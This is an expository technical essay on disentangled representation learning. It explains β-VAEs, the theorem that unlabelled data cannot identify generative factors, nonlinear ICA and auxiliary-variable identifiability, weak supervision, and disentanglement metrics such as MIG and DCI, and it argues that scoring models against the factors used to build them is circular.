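# Supervised disentanglement and the circularity of recovering imposed latent factors

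## Latent factors, disentanglement and the circularity problem

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to represent each underlying property of the data separately in a model's internal code. For pictures of objects, the properties might be colour, size and position, and ideally one number in the code changes with colour and nothing else. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the code with a list of properties drawn up beforehand. Often they have also used that list to train the model or to choose among trained models. It is then hard to tell from a good match whether the model picked out the properties because they stand out in the data or only because the researchers built them in.

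A program draws one coloured square on a black background. Before each drawing it picks four numbers at random: the hue, the side length, and the horizontal and vertical position of the centre. The resulting image has 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers. The four numbers picked at the start are the generative factors, the variables that researchers assume produce the data. The usual notation is z for the factors and x for the image, and an unsupervised learner receives only x. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard assumption as a two-step process: z is drawn from a distribution P(z), and x is then drawn from a distribution P(x|z) that depends on z.

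A representation is the vector r(x) that a model computes from the image, and each of its coordinates is a latent dimension. The representation is disentangled when each latent dimension varies with at most one generative factor; otherwise it is entangled. Suppose a model computes a = (size + hue)/√2 and b = (size − hue)/√2. Changing the square's size or hue changes both a and b, so the representation is entangled. Both factors can still be recovered, since a + b = √2 · size and a − b = √2 · hue. An entangled representation can therefore hold as much information as a disentangled one.

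Definitions of disentanglement differ in detail, and none is generally accepted. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) requires exactly one coordinate, or group of coordinates, per factor and the reverse, which rules out a code that omits hue. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) starts from symmetry transformations of the world, such as shifts and rotations, and allows a factor to occupy several dimensions. This suits orientation, because a code needs two numbers, a cosine and a sine, to represent an angle without a jump at 360 degrees. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two conditions on the images that a model generates from its code, and either can hold without the other. A dimension is consistent with size if holding it fixed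 keeps the square's size fixed, whatever the other dimensions do. It is restricted to size if changing it alone changes nothing about the square except its size.

Such codes are appealing partly for practical reasons. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential review, recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. One hope is that disentangled codes would be interpretable, so that a person could read the square's size from one coordinate. Moving the hue coordinate and redrawing the image would give the same square in another colour, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, list this kind of control among the main motives. Disentangled codes could also help a model transfer what it has learned to new cases. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, give the example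 of a classifier that relies only on the shape coordinate, which should work just as well on a big red apple as on a small green one. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, want the same kind of transfer to new treatments, patients or species.

### From the autoencoder to the β-VAE

Many of the early experiments use variants of a network called the variational autoencoder (VAE). A plain autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the 12,288 pixel values into a short code of, say, ten numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the output resemble the input. The code therefore has to summarise what varies among the squares, but the objective doesn't favour using one coordinate per factor. A flexible decoder could reconstruct the image just as well from the mixtures a and b as from size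 and hue.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code noisy. For each image their encoder outputs two numbers per latent dimension, a mean μ and a spread σ. Write h for the resulting code, since z already stands for the factors (papers on VAEs often use z for both). Its j-th coordinate is

$$h_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where ε is a fresh random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the randomness enters as a separate ingredient, training can still adjust μ and σ by following gradients. The decoder takes h and computes a probability distribution over images. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the encoder as an approximate inverse of this generative half: one runs from hidden variables to pixels, the other from pixels back to plausible hidden variables. Researchers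 usually take the means, without the noise, as the representation r(x).

The training objective has two terms. The reconstruction term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the noise. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the encoder's distribution for the image with a fixed prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and no dependence between coordinates. With a Gaussian encoder whose noise is independent across dimensions, the divergence is

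$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The penalty equals zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, and the code is then pure noise that carries no information about the image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel. Spreading the means apart or shrinking the noise lets the channel carry more information but raises the penalty.

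The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies that penalty by a constant β, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(h\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid h)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(h\mid x)\,\|\,p(h)\right),$$

where q(h|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|h) the decoder's and p(h) the prior. Setting β to 1 gives the original VAE. To see what a larger value does, take a dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image. Its divergence is about 2.3. At β = 1 the dimension is worth using for that image if it adds more than 2.3 to the reconstruction term, and at β = 4 it has to add more than 9.2.

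Higgins and colleagues expected a tighter limit on the information in the code, together with a prior whose coordinates are independent, to favour disentangled codes but make reconstructions somewhat less sharp. Burgess and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism. When the reconstruction term compares images pixel by pixel, misplacing a shape by a few pixels greatly worsens the match, so a model with little capacity gains most from encoding position, and only later from encoding size. Because factors contribute unequally to reconstruction, the model does best to encode them with unequal precision. The encoder's noise is independent across coordinates, so it can set precision only one coordinate at a time, which favours axes that line up with factors.

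Independent latent coordinates need not match the generative factors, as Higgins and colleagues warned. Łazęcka (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, makes the same point about unsupervised methods generally. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which factors are the true ones, so the choice has to be based on something else.

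### How designers impose factors

An inductive bias is anything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another that fits equally well, such as the penalty in the β-VAE. An imposed factor is more specific because a designer has chosen it and built it in. Designers can do this in several ways, some of which are easy to overlook.

The simplest way to supervise disentanglement is to put labels in the training loss. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) adds a weighted term to a VAE objective that compares the code with recorded factor values for a small set of images. For example, if someone recorded the hue, size and position of 100 squares, the extra term would tie one dimension of the code to size on those 100, while the unlabelled squares would continue to train the rest of the objective.

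Labels can also affect the result after training, through supervised selection. In the same study, the researchers trained groups of 36 models without labels, using six hyperparameter settings and six random seeds. They then scored every model on 100 or 1,000 labelled images and kept the best, so the labels determined which model was chosen even though they weren't used to adjust any weights. Selection by eye has the same effect when a researcher varies one latent dimension at a time, looks at the decoded images, and keeps a model whose dimensions seem meaningful. Locatello and colleagues count this as supervision too, and argue that researchers should make it explicit.

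Weak supervision supplies indirect information about factors. Shu and colleagues analyse pairs of images that share a known factor, such as two squares of the same hue, and pairs labelled by which square is larger. Such pairs can be easier to collect than labels for individual images. Photographing different people in the same glasses, for example, is simpler than defining a scale for styles of glasses. Locatello, Poole and colleagues don't require knowing which factors a pair shares. Their method encodes both images and averages the coordinates on which the two encodings differ least, so that only the remaining coordinates can account for the difference between the images. Two video frames in which the square slides sideways could serve as a pair. The pairs still reflect a choice of factors, because if hue and size always changed together, the method would have no basis for separating them.

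A designer can instead assign a concept to each dimension before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit for each concept on a list, and add a loss that aligns each unit with its concept. For knee X-rays, their list has ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

The data set can also impose factors. Higgins and colleagues built theirs from every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and a 32-by-32 grid of positions, for a total of 737,280 images. Each size occurs equally often at each position, so the factors are independent, and the pixels change only slightly between neighbouring values. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, point out that the standard benchmarks all have an explicit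 recipe of this kind. They argue that VAEs benefit from a convenient match between the factors in the recipe and the directions of greatest local variation in the images. Architecture can impose factors too. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that model atoms and molecules, treats it as a source of bias separate from the training objective and the diversity of the data.

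### The circular pattern

Any of these routes can feed the same three-step procedure:

1. Researchers choose a list of factors.
2. They train a model towards those factors, or select a model for matching them.
3. They score the model against the same list.

Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) provide an early and unusually clear case of recovering imposed factors in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*. For images of faces, they chose the face's left–right angle, its up–down angle and the direction of the light as factors. They reserved one dimension of a 200-dimensional code for each and left the other 197 for identity, expression and everything else. In some training batches, only the left–right angle changed. Before decoding such a batch, they replaced all the other dimensions with their batch averages, which forced the reserved dimension to account for all the differences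 between the images. A modified gradient also drew the other dimensions towards their averages. They then compared the encoder's output with the true angles on test images. A close fit is fair evidence that the procedure works, but poor evidence that networks trained on faces tend to separate the angle without such training.

The circularity can be weaker. Higgins and colleagues propose using the same metric to choose β, when some labels exist, and to compare finished models. The list of factors then influences only one training constant, and a search over β can find a size dimension only if some value of β yields one. A high score is therefore less assured than in the face network, although the same list of factors also generated the images.

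Methods that train without labels can still depend on a predefined list of factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists as a limitation that its method, like most earlier ones, assumes the target factors are known in advance. *What We Don't C* (2025) notes that even unsupervised approaches typically need ground-truth factors for validation.

A result is circular evidence when somebody offers it as a discovery about a model although the design of the model or test would have produced it anyway. Probability makes the point exact. Let H be the hypothesis that a network would form a separate size dimension without labels. A high score supports H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

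$$\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid H)}{P(\text{high score}\mid \text{not } H)}$$

As an invented example, suppose a loss with size labels produces a high score 95 times in 100 whether or not H is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a high score doesn't change the probability of H. Suppose instead that nothing in the design favours size, and high scores occur 60 times in 100 if H is true and 5 times in 100 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 12. The two models could have the same high score, but only the second model's score would be evidence for H.

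### Three claims that one score may serve

Say that a latent dimension in a trained model scores highly for size. People may take the score to support any of these claims:

- Training reached its target.
- The representation contains the factor.
- The model would have formed and used the factor even if nobody had built it in.

A high score on fresh images is good evidence that training reached its target. Imposing the factor does not undermine this claim, because the test is whether the imposition worked. The claim is not trivial, since training can fail, or the dimension can follow size only on the labelled squares.

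Containing a factor is a much weaker condition than disentangling it. The mixtures a and b contain size, and so do the raw pixels, since a simple program can recover the side length by counting the coloured ones. A claim of containment is therefore informative only alongside a statement of how simple the readout is. Such a claim also does not establish whether the dimension has leakage, meaning information beyond the factor it is named after.

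The score does not measure what a model would have done without the imposition, because that would require a different training run. Shu and colleagues address the related question of whether disentanglement comes from the supervision or from the model's own inductive bias. They count a form of supervision as sufficient only if some learning algorithm can use it to recover the factor, whichever process in a stated class generated the data. A proof of sufficiency shows that the supervision is responsible for recovering the factor, but not whether a model would learn it unprompted. Koh and colleagues contrast their own models with methods that search an already trained network for human concepts. Those methods depend on the network having learned the concepts without being given them. Because they can fail when it has not, a success is evidence that it has.

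A model can represent a factor without using it. A score that compares r(x) with z doesn't measure how later layers use r(x), and a classifier could give a weight of zero to a dimension that encodes size perfectly. In a concept bottleneck model, the final prediction does depend on the named units, but the design imposes this dependence, just as it imposes the names, because the architecture leaves no other path from the image to the answer.

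## Why unlabelled data cannot determine the factors

A model will form a separate size dimension unprompted only if something makes it prefer size to mixtures that would serve equally well. Unlabelled images alone do not create that preference. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), and Locatello and colleagues repeated it in the 2020 journal version. The theorem shows that if two or more factors vary continuously and independently of one another, there are infinitely many ways to recombine them into new factors with exactly the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

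In symbols, let z have d > 1 coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = ∏ p(z_i), which is another way of saying that the factors are independent. An infinite family of one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, then satisfies

$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i,j.$$

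The inequalities between vectors apply to each coordinate. The first condition means that z and f(z) have the same distribution. The second means that a small change to any one old factor changes all the new ones, except possibly on a set of points with probability zero.

### Building the alternative factors

Mixing two factors directly would not prove the theorem, because the mixtures can depend on each other. Suppose that size and hue vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and take the mixtures a = (size + hue)/√2 and b = (size − hue)/√2. When a reaches its maximum of √2, size and hue must both be 1, so b must be 0. When a is near the middle of its range, b can take a wide range of values. A learner looking for independent factors could use this dependence to reject the mixtures.

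The proof gets round this by mixing the factors while they are Gaussian. Independent Gaussians with equal spread form a perfectly round cloud, and rotating a round cloud leaves it as it was. The construction has four steps:

1. Replace the value of each factor with its cumulative probability, the chance of drawing that value or a smaller one. Whatever the factor's original distribution, the result is uniform between 0 and 1.
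2. Convert each uniform number into a Gaussian one with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The products are again independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes all the factors.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which gives each coordinate its original distribution back.

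Writing F for step 1, the whole map is

$$f(z)=F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big).$$

Only the multiplication by A combines coordinates. The other steps transform each coordinate separately, with slopes that are almost never zero. Since the entry A_ij is also not zero, new factor i depends on old factor j.

For two uniform factors, step 1 changes nothing, and a 45-degree rotation gives these values:

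| Old factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |

Raising only the first old factor from 0.5 to 0.9 raises both new factors from 0.50 to 0.82. Raising only the second old factor raises one new factor and lowers the other.

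The square's four factors work the same way. A matrix with ½ on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else is orthogonal and has no zeros. It turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into about (0.74, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26), so changing the hue alone shifts all four new factors. The matrix belongs to a family that Locatello and colleagues use to show that infinitely many such maps exist. Each matrix in the family has the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where the first entry of the vector v is √α, every other entry is √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and α is any number between 0 and 0.5. With d = 4 and α = 0.25, every entry of v is ½, which gives the matrix above.

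### Two programs with the same images

Let G be the part of the square program that turns the four numbers into an image. A rival program could draw four numbers from the same distribution, apply the inverse of f to them, and pass the result to G. Because f leaves the distribution unchanged, the numbers that reach G have the same distribution in both programs, and so do the images. But adjusting any one of the rival program's factors changes the square's hue, size and position together.

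Suppose an unsupervised method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to hue, size and position. It would find the same representation from the rival program's images, since the images are the same, but that representation is completely entangled with respect to the rival's factors. No method that uses only the images can find a representation that is disentangled with respect to both sets of factors. More data would not help, because the two programs produce exactly the same distribution of images.

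The rival program is absurdly contrived, but only by a standard that does not come from the images, such as a preference for short programs or for factors that have names. Such a standard is an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues conclude that biases are necessary in both the model and the data. Biases in the model are needed so that training settles on a particular set of solutions, and biases in the data are needed so that those solutions match the process that generated the data.

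### The precedent in signal processing

Researchers in signal processing had met the same obstacle two decades earlier. Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the case in which each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. If the sources are Gaussian, any rotation of them fits the recordings equally well. If they are non-Gaussian, rotating them makes them dependent, as with the mixtures of uniform size and hue, so the requirement of independence determines the sources except for their order and scale.

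This rescue fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and that they differ by more than order and scale. The full paper followed in 1999. For two recordings x₁ and x₂, one can compute

$$y = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

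the cumulative probability of the second recording given the first. Whatever the value of x₁, y is uniform between 0 and 1, so y is independent of x₁. The raw recording x₁ would then pass as a source, however many voices it contains.

The 2019 theorem adds an explicit pair of latent spaces that have the same distribution but are entangled in every coordinate, which is the form of the result that disentanglement researchers needed. It also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as the uniform distribution. Locatello and colleagues say the theorem should not surprise anyone who knows the work on ICA.

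The theorem covers only factors that are independent and have a density, so it does not apply to a factor such as shape, with three possible values. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved a related result, that a model is unidentifiable whenever its prior over the latent variables does not depend on an additional observed variable. Such models include the VAE and the β-VAE.

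The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generative model. A method can still succeed on data with a suitable structure, as VAEs often do on the standard benchmarks.

### Identifiability from an extra variable

One way to restore identifiability is to observe something besides the image. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that every observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Given u, the factors are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians:

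$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

Each T is a fixed function of one factor, such as z² for a Gaussian whose variance differs between groups. The weights λ depend on u, Q is a baseline, and Z is a normalising constant. The function from factors to observations can be almost any function that never maps two settings of the factors to the same point. The distributions must vary enough with u that, for n factors with k functions each, there are nk + 1 values of u at which the weights differ in nk independent directions.

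Dividing images into groups can help identify the factors. For example, two independent Gaussian factors might generate three groups of images. Both factors have variance 1 in group A, but the first has variance 4 in group B and the second has variance 4 in group C. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves their distribution unchanged in group A, but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in group B and −0.6 in group C. A method that requires the factors to be independent within every group can therefore rule out this rotation.

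In the limit of unlimited data, the guarantee is that the learned code h matches the true factors up to a linear map:

$$T(z)=M\,\tilde T(h)+c,$$

where M is an invertible matrix, c a constant vector, and T̃ the learned counterpart of T. M can still mix factors. Under smoothness conditions it reduces to a reordering if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and T rises and falls, as z² does. What remains open is the order of the factors and a separate, possibly nonlinear, scale for each. One common case is an exception. If the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means, one can rotate the factors and the means together without changing the data, so the mixing stays.

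Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method, iVAE, on artificial signals. They generated five sources in 40 segments of 1,000 samples, gave the sources different variances in different segments, and mixed them with a neural network. After matching each source to its closest latent dimension, they measured an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a third variant failed to recover the sources. Because they generated the signals to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the test supports the theorem and the training procedure but doesn't show whether photographs or recordings come with a suitable u. The published paper also claimed a guarantee for discrete observations, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in the proof.

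*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the identifiability problem as resolved by auxiliary variables. This is fair when someone has recorded a suitable variable. But the method recovers whatever factors are independent within the groups that variable defines, so choosing how to group the data gives the designer another way to influence which factors emerge.

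### Identifiability from labels and pairs

Weak supervision adds information about particular factors. Shu and colleagues prove their guarantees with the two conditions described earlier, consistency and restrictiveness. Let h₁ be the dimension meant for size, h₂ and h₂′ two independent draws of all the other dimensions given h₁, g the learned generator, and s(x) the true size of the square in image x. The dimension is consistent with size if

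$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(s(g(h_1,h_2))-s(g(h_1,h_2'))\big)^2\big]=0,$$

and it is restricted to size if the corresponding average is zero for every other factor when one redraws only h₁.

The theorem assumes that each image is a deterministic function of its factors and that the factors can be recovered exactly from the image. The trained generator must also reproduce the joint distribution of the images and the supervision. Under these conditions, labels for size, pairs of images that share a size, and pairs ranked by size each guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness.

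Changing a code's size coordinate can also change hue, even if that coordinate equals the true size in every image. For example, suppose hue is measured as a fraction of the way round the colour circle, and is uniform and independent of size. One possible code has size as its first coordinate and size plus hue as its second, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The second coordinate, like hue, is uniform and independent of size, so the code is compatible with all the images and all the size labels. A square of size 0.3 and hue 0.2 has the code (0.3, 0.5). Raising only the first coordinate to 0.6 gives a square of size 0.6 and hue 0.9, since 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5.

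Supervising all the other factors guarantees restrictiveness for the remaining one, because consistency for one set of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for the rest. A representation that is consistent for every factor separately is therefore fully disentangled. Combining pairs that share hue and size with pairs that share size and horizontal position guarantees consistency for size alone. Labels also fix the scale of a coordinate, whereas shared-factor pairs determine the coordinate only up to a one-to-one relabelling.

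Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, supervising each for either consistency or restrictiveness on a single factor. The two properties were strongly correlated across the models, although the supervision guaranteed only the one it targeted. Shu and colleagues attribute the other to the models' inductive bias but leave the reason open. They suspect that this correlation has led many researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it. The property that was not guaranteed is better evidence about the models than the guaranteed one, because the labels do not account for it. It may still partly result from the design of Shapes3D, which contains every combination of its factors.

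The guarantee that Locatello, Poole and colleagues give for image pairs requires less information, because nobody has to know which factors a pair shares. In their model, the second image keeps some of the first image's factors and redraws the other k. They assume that all factors have the same continuous distribution, that the function from factors to images is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that the learner knows k. They also assume that each factor has some chance of being the only one held fixed within both of two randomly chosen pairs. With unlimited data, any model of this form that reproduces the distribution of pairs is then disentangled, although the order of the factors and a separate rescaling of each remain undetermined.

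The rotation worked out above shows that the information identifying the factors comes from how the pairs are chosen. Two images with factors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) share the second factor. In the rotated coordinates they are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.82, 0.82), which differ in both coordinates, so a model that requires each pair to share a coordinate cannot use the rotated factors. If somebody instead collected pairs in which one of the rotated factors stayed fixed, the theorem would imply that the model recovers the rotated factors.

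Some identifiability theorems guarantee less than disentanglement. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) studies canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes two views of the same thing and finds functions of each that correlate as strongly as possible. If the latent factors follow certain families of distributions, nonlinear CCA recovers them up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a shift. The entangled code made of a and b is such a mixture of size and hue, so it would satisfy the guarantee.

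### Identifiability from geometry

Other theorems restrict the function that turns factors into data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that this function is locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes to different factors alter any image in perpendicular directions. This determines the factors except for one constant rotation or reflection of the whole code. Assuming that at most one factor is Gaussian removes this ambiguity, as it does in linear ICA, where only the factors' order and scale remain undetermined.

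A white bar of fixed height on a black background illustrates the two conditions. The bar can be described by its centre c and half-width w. Moving the centre to the right adds pixels at the right edge and removes as many at the left, while widening the bar adds pixels at both edges. These changes are perpendicular, because their pixel-by-pixel products at the two edges cancel when summed. But the bar can also be described by the positions of its edges, c − w and c + w, and changes in these are perpendicular too, because they affect different pixels. Apart from a change of scale, the two descriptions differ by a 45-degree rotation, and geometry gives no basis for choosing between them.

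Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses between descriptions of the data by whether their factors are independent. Suppose a program draws the centre c uniformly between 30 and 34 pixels and the half-width w, independently, between 2 and 6. A left edge at 24 then forces the right edge to be at 36, so the edges are dependent and ICA can reject them. If the program had instead drawn the two edges independently, ICA would have rejected centre and width. Both descriptions make sense to a person, which suggests that "the true factors" in theorems about ICA means little more than the factors that happened to vary independently.

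### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had generally treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the same kind of model again always gives the same result, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the result also matches factors that generated the data. Both definitions allow an error ε. For representations r and r′ from two perfectly trained models, they require respectively

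$$\|r-m\circ r'\|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|m\circ r-z\|\le\varepsilon$$

for some map m from a permitted class.

Their statistical guarantee relies mainly on assumptions about the model. It assumes that training fully determines the network's outputs, and that the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two runs then give the same representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error bound proportional to √(2L + L²). That expression is 0 when L is 0, about 0.46 when L is 0.1, and about 1.7 when L is 1. Applying ICA to the learned representation can leave only the order and sign of the coordinates undetermined, again with some error.

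None of this connects the coordinates to anything outside the model. To get structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, and that the true function from factors to data nearly preserves small distances. Under these assumptions, ICA recovers the factors approximately, up to order and sign.

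One test of the statistical claim compared pairs of separately trained networks. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 with the best reordering of dimensions and 0.150 with the best rotation. ICA, which receives no information about how the two runs' codes correspond, reached 0.202, a quarter of the possible improvement from reordering to rotation. For autoencoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images, it achieved nearly 60 per cent of that improvement. These comparisons need no list of factors, so they avoid the circularity of scoring a model against the factors used to build it. But they also establish less, because two runs with the same architecture and objective may match only because they share a bias.

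To test the structural claim, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image data sets and scored how far each latent dimension encoded a single factor. Adding ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, above the β-VAE's 0.59, but the improvement varied widely between data sets. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D and by more than 0.2 on two sets of computer-rendered rooms, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a robot arm. The assumptions may suit synthetic images better than photographs, although the data sets differ in other ways too. The comparison also followed an earlier protocol that uses labels to select models, so the list of factors influenced the result before the final scoring.

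### What the assumptions rest on

All the structural guarantees are conditional. If the data arose in a certain way, then a model that fits the data perfectly will recover the factors. The data can show that this assumption is false. For example, if every code that fits the images has dependent coordinates in some group, then the factors were not independent in that group.

A good fit to the data cannot show that the true factors meet the independence assumption of Khemakhem and colleagues. Suppose that some images come from factors z that meet all their assumptions, and that a one-to-one map mixes these factors so that they become dependent. In a second world, the mixed factors are the true ones, and the process that makes images first undoes the mixing. Both worlds produce the same images with the same values of u, so the method returns z in both. In the second world z is the wrong answer,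 because the true factors are dependent. The same argument applies to image pairs, since two images that agree on some coordinates of z might agree on none of the true factors in the second world.

Support for the assumptions therefore has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Someone who moves a single joint of a robot arm between two photographs knows that the other joint angles stayed the same, but the lighting may have changed unnoticed. Locatello, Poole and colleagues tested the effect of such a mistake by giving two older methods information about only one changed factor when others had often changed too, and the disentanglement scores fell. In their main experiments, they made the pairs by resampling the recorded factors of benchmark images, so the assumption about shared factors was true by construction. The factors that the models recovered were the ones the researchers had resampled.

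Some assumptions are difficult to check even partially. Nelson and colleagues point out that one earlier guarantee, for models that learn by comparing altered copies of the same input, depends on a condition that nobody can verify without access to the true factors. They also say that the main limitation of their own work is that its assumption about distances is difficult to test.

The guarantees also assume ideal training. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the iVAE theory requires an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true distribution of factors given the data, infinite data, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum. No trained network is certain to meet any of these conditions. In one of six tests that combined different kinds of pairs, Shu and colleagues got a result that contradicted their theory and traced it to a network that had failed to reproduce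 the training distribution.

Every science infers hidden causes under assumptions it cannot prove, but scientists usually test those assumptions through consequences they did not build in. Khemakhem and colleagues attempted this with brain scans from one person on 84 days, using the day as u. Nobody knew the true sources, so they checked the causal links they inferred between six brain regions against known anatomy. Two of the links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, though both corresponded to indirect effects.

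Nelson and colleagues used a better control in their work on microscope images of cells. They applied ICA to the code of an existing autoencoder, trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene was disrupted, and tested them on held-out batches of cells. For the gene MTOR, the classifiers scored 0.663 on the original code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the code to remove correlations raised the score to 0.690, and then rotating it with ICA raised it to 0.705. Using a random rotation instead of ICA gave 0.679. A rotation preserves all the information in the code, so the difference between 0.705 and 0.679 reflects the choice of axes. The difference is small, but ICA found those axes without using a list of biological factors.

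## How disentanglement metrics depend on the evaluator's factors

The gene test evaluated a code's axes by how useful they were for a task, without a list of biological factors. Researchers more often use a disentanglement metric, a score that compares a representation with a list of factors that the evaluator supplies. The common metrics all require this list, but they make the comparison in different ways and can give conflicting results for the same representation.

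### The main scores

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. For a factor with a finite number of values, it cannot exceed the factor's entropy H, which measures the uncertainty at the outset. MIG takes the latent dimension with the most information about a factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up. If the list has K factors and r_j is the j-th coordinate of the representation, then

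$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(r_{j(k)};z_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)}I(r_j;z_k)\Big),$$

where j(k) is the dimension with the most information about factor k. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information to lower the score of two kinds of code. In the first, the axes are at an angle to the factors, so several dimensions carry some information about each factor. The second is a redundant code, in which one dimension repeats what another captures.

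A continuous variable carries infinite information about itself, so evaluators usually sort the values into bins before measuring that information. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 images and 20 bins per dimension. They score the encoder's mean output, whereas the original version of the metric includes the encoder's noise. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions, and including the noise lowers the score.

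Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) separately. They train one regressor per factor to predict its value from the whole code, and they choose a type of regressor that reveals how much each latent dimension contributes. Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, with L dimensions and K factors. Dividing each entry by its row total or its column total gives

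$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{ik}},\qquad Q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{l}R_{lj}}.$$

The disentanglement of dimension i and the completeness of factor j are then

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}Q_{ij}\log_L Q_{ij}.$$

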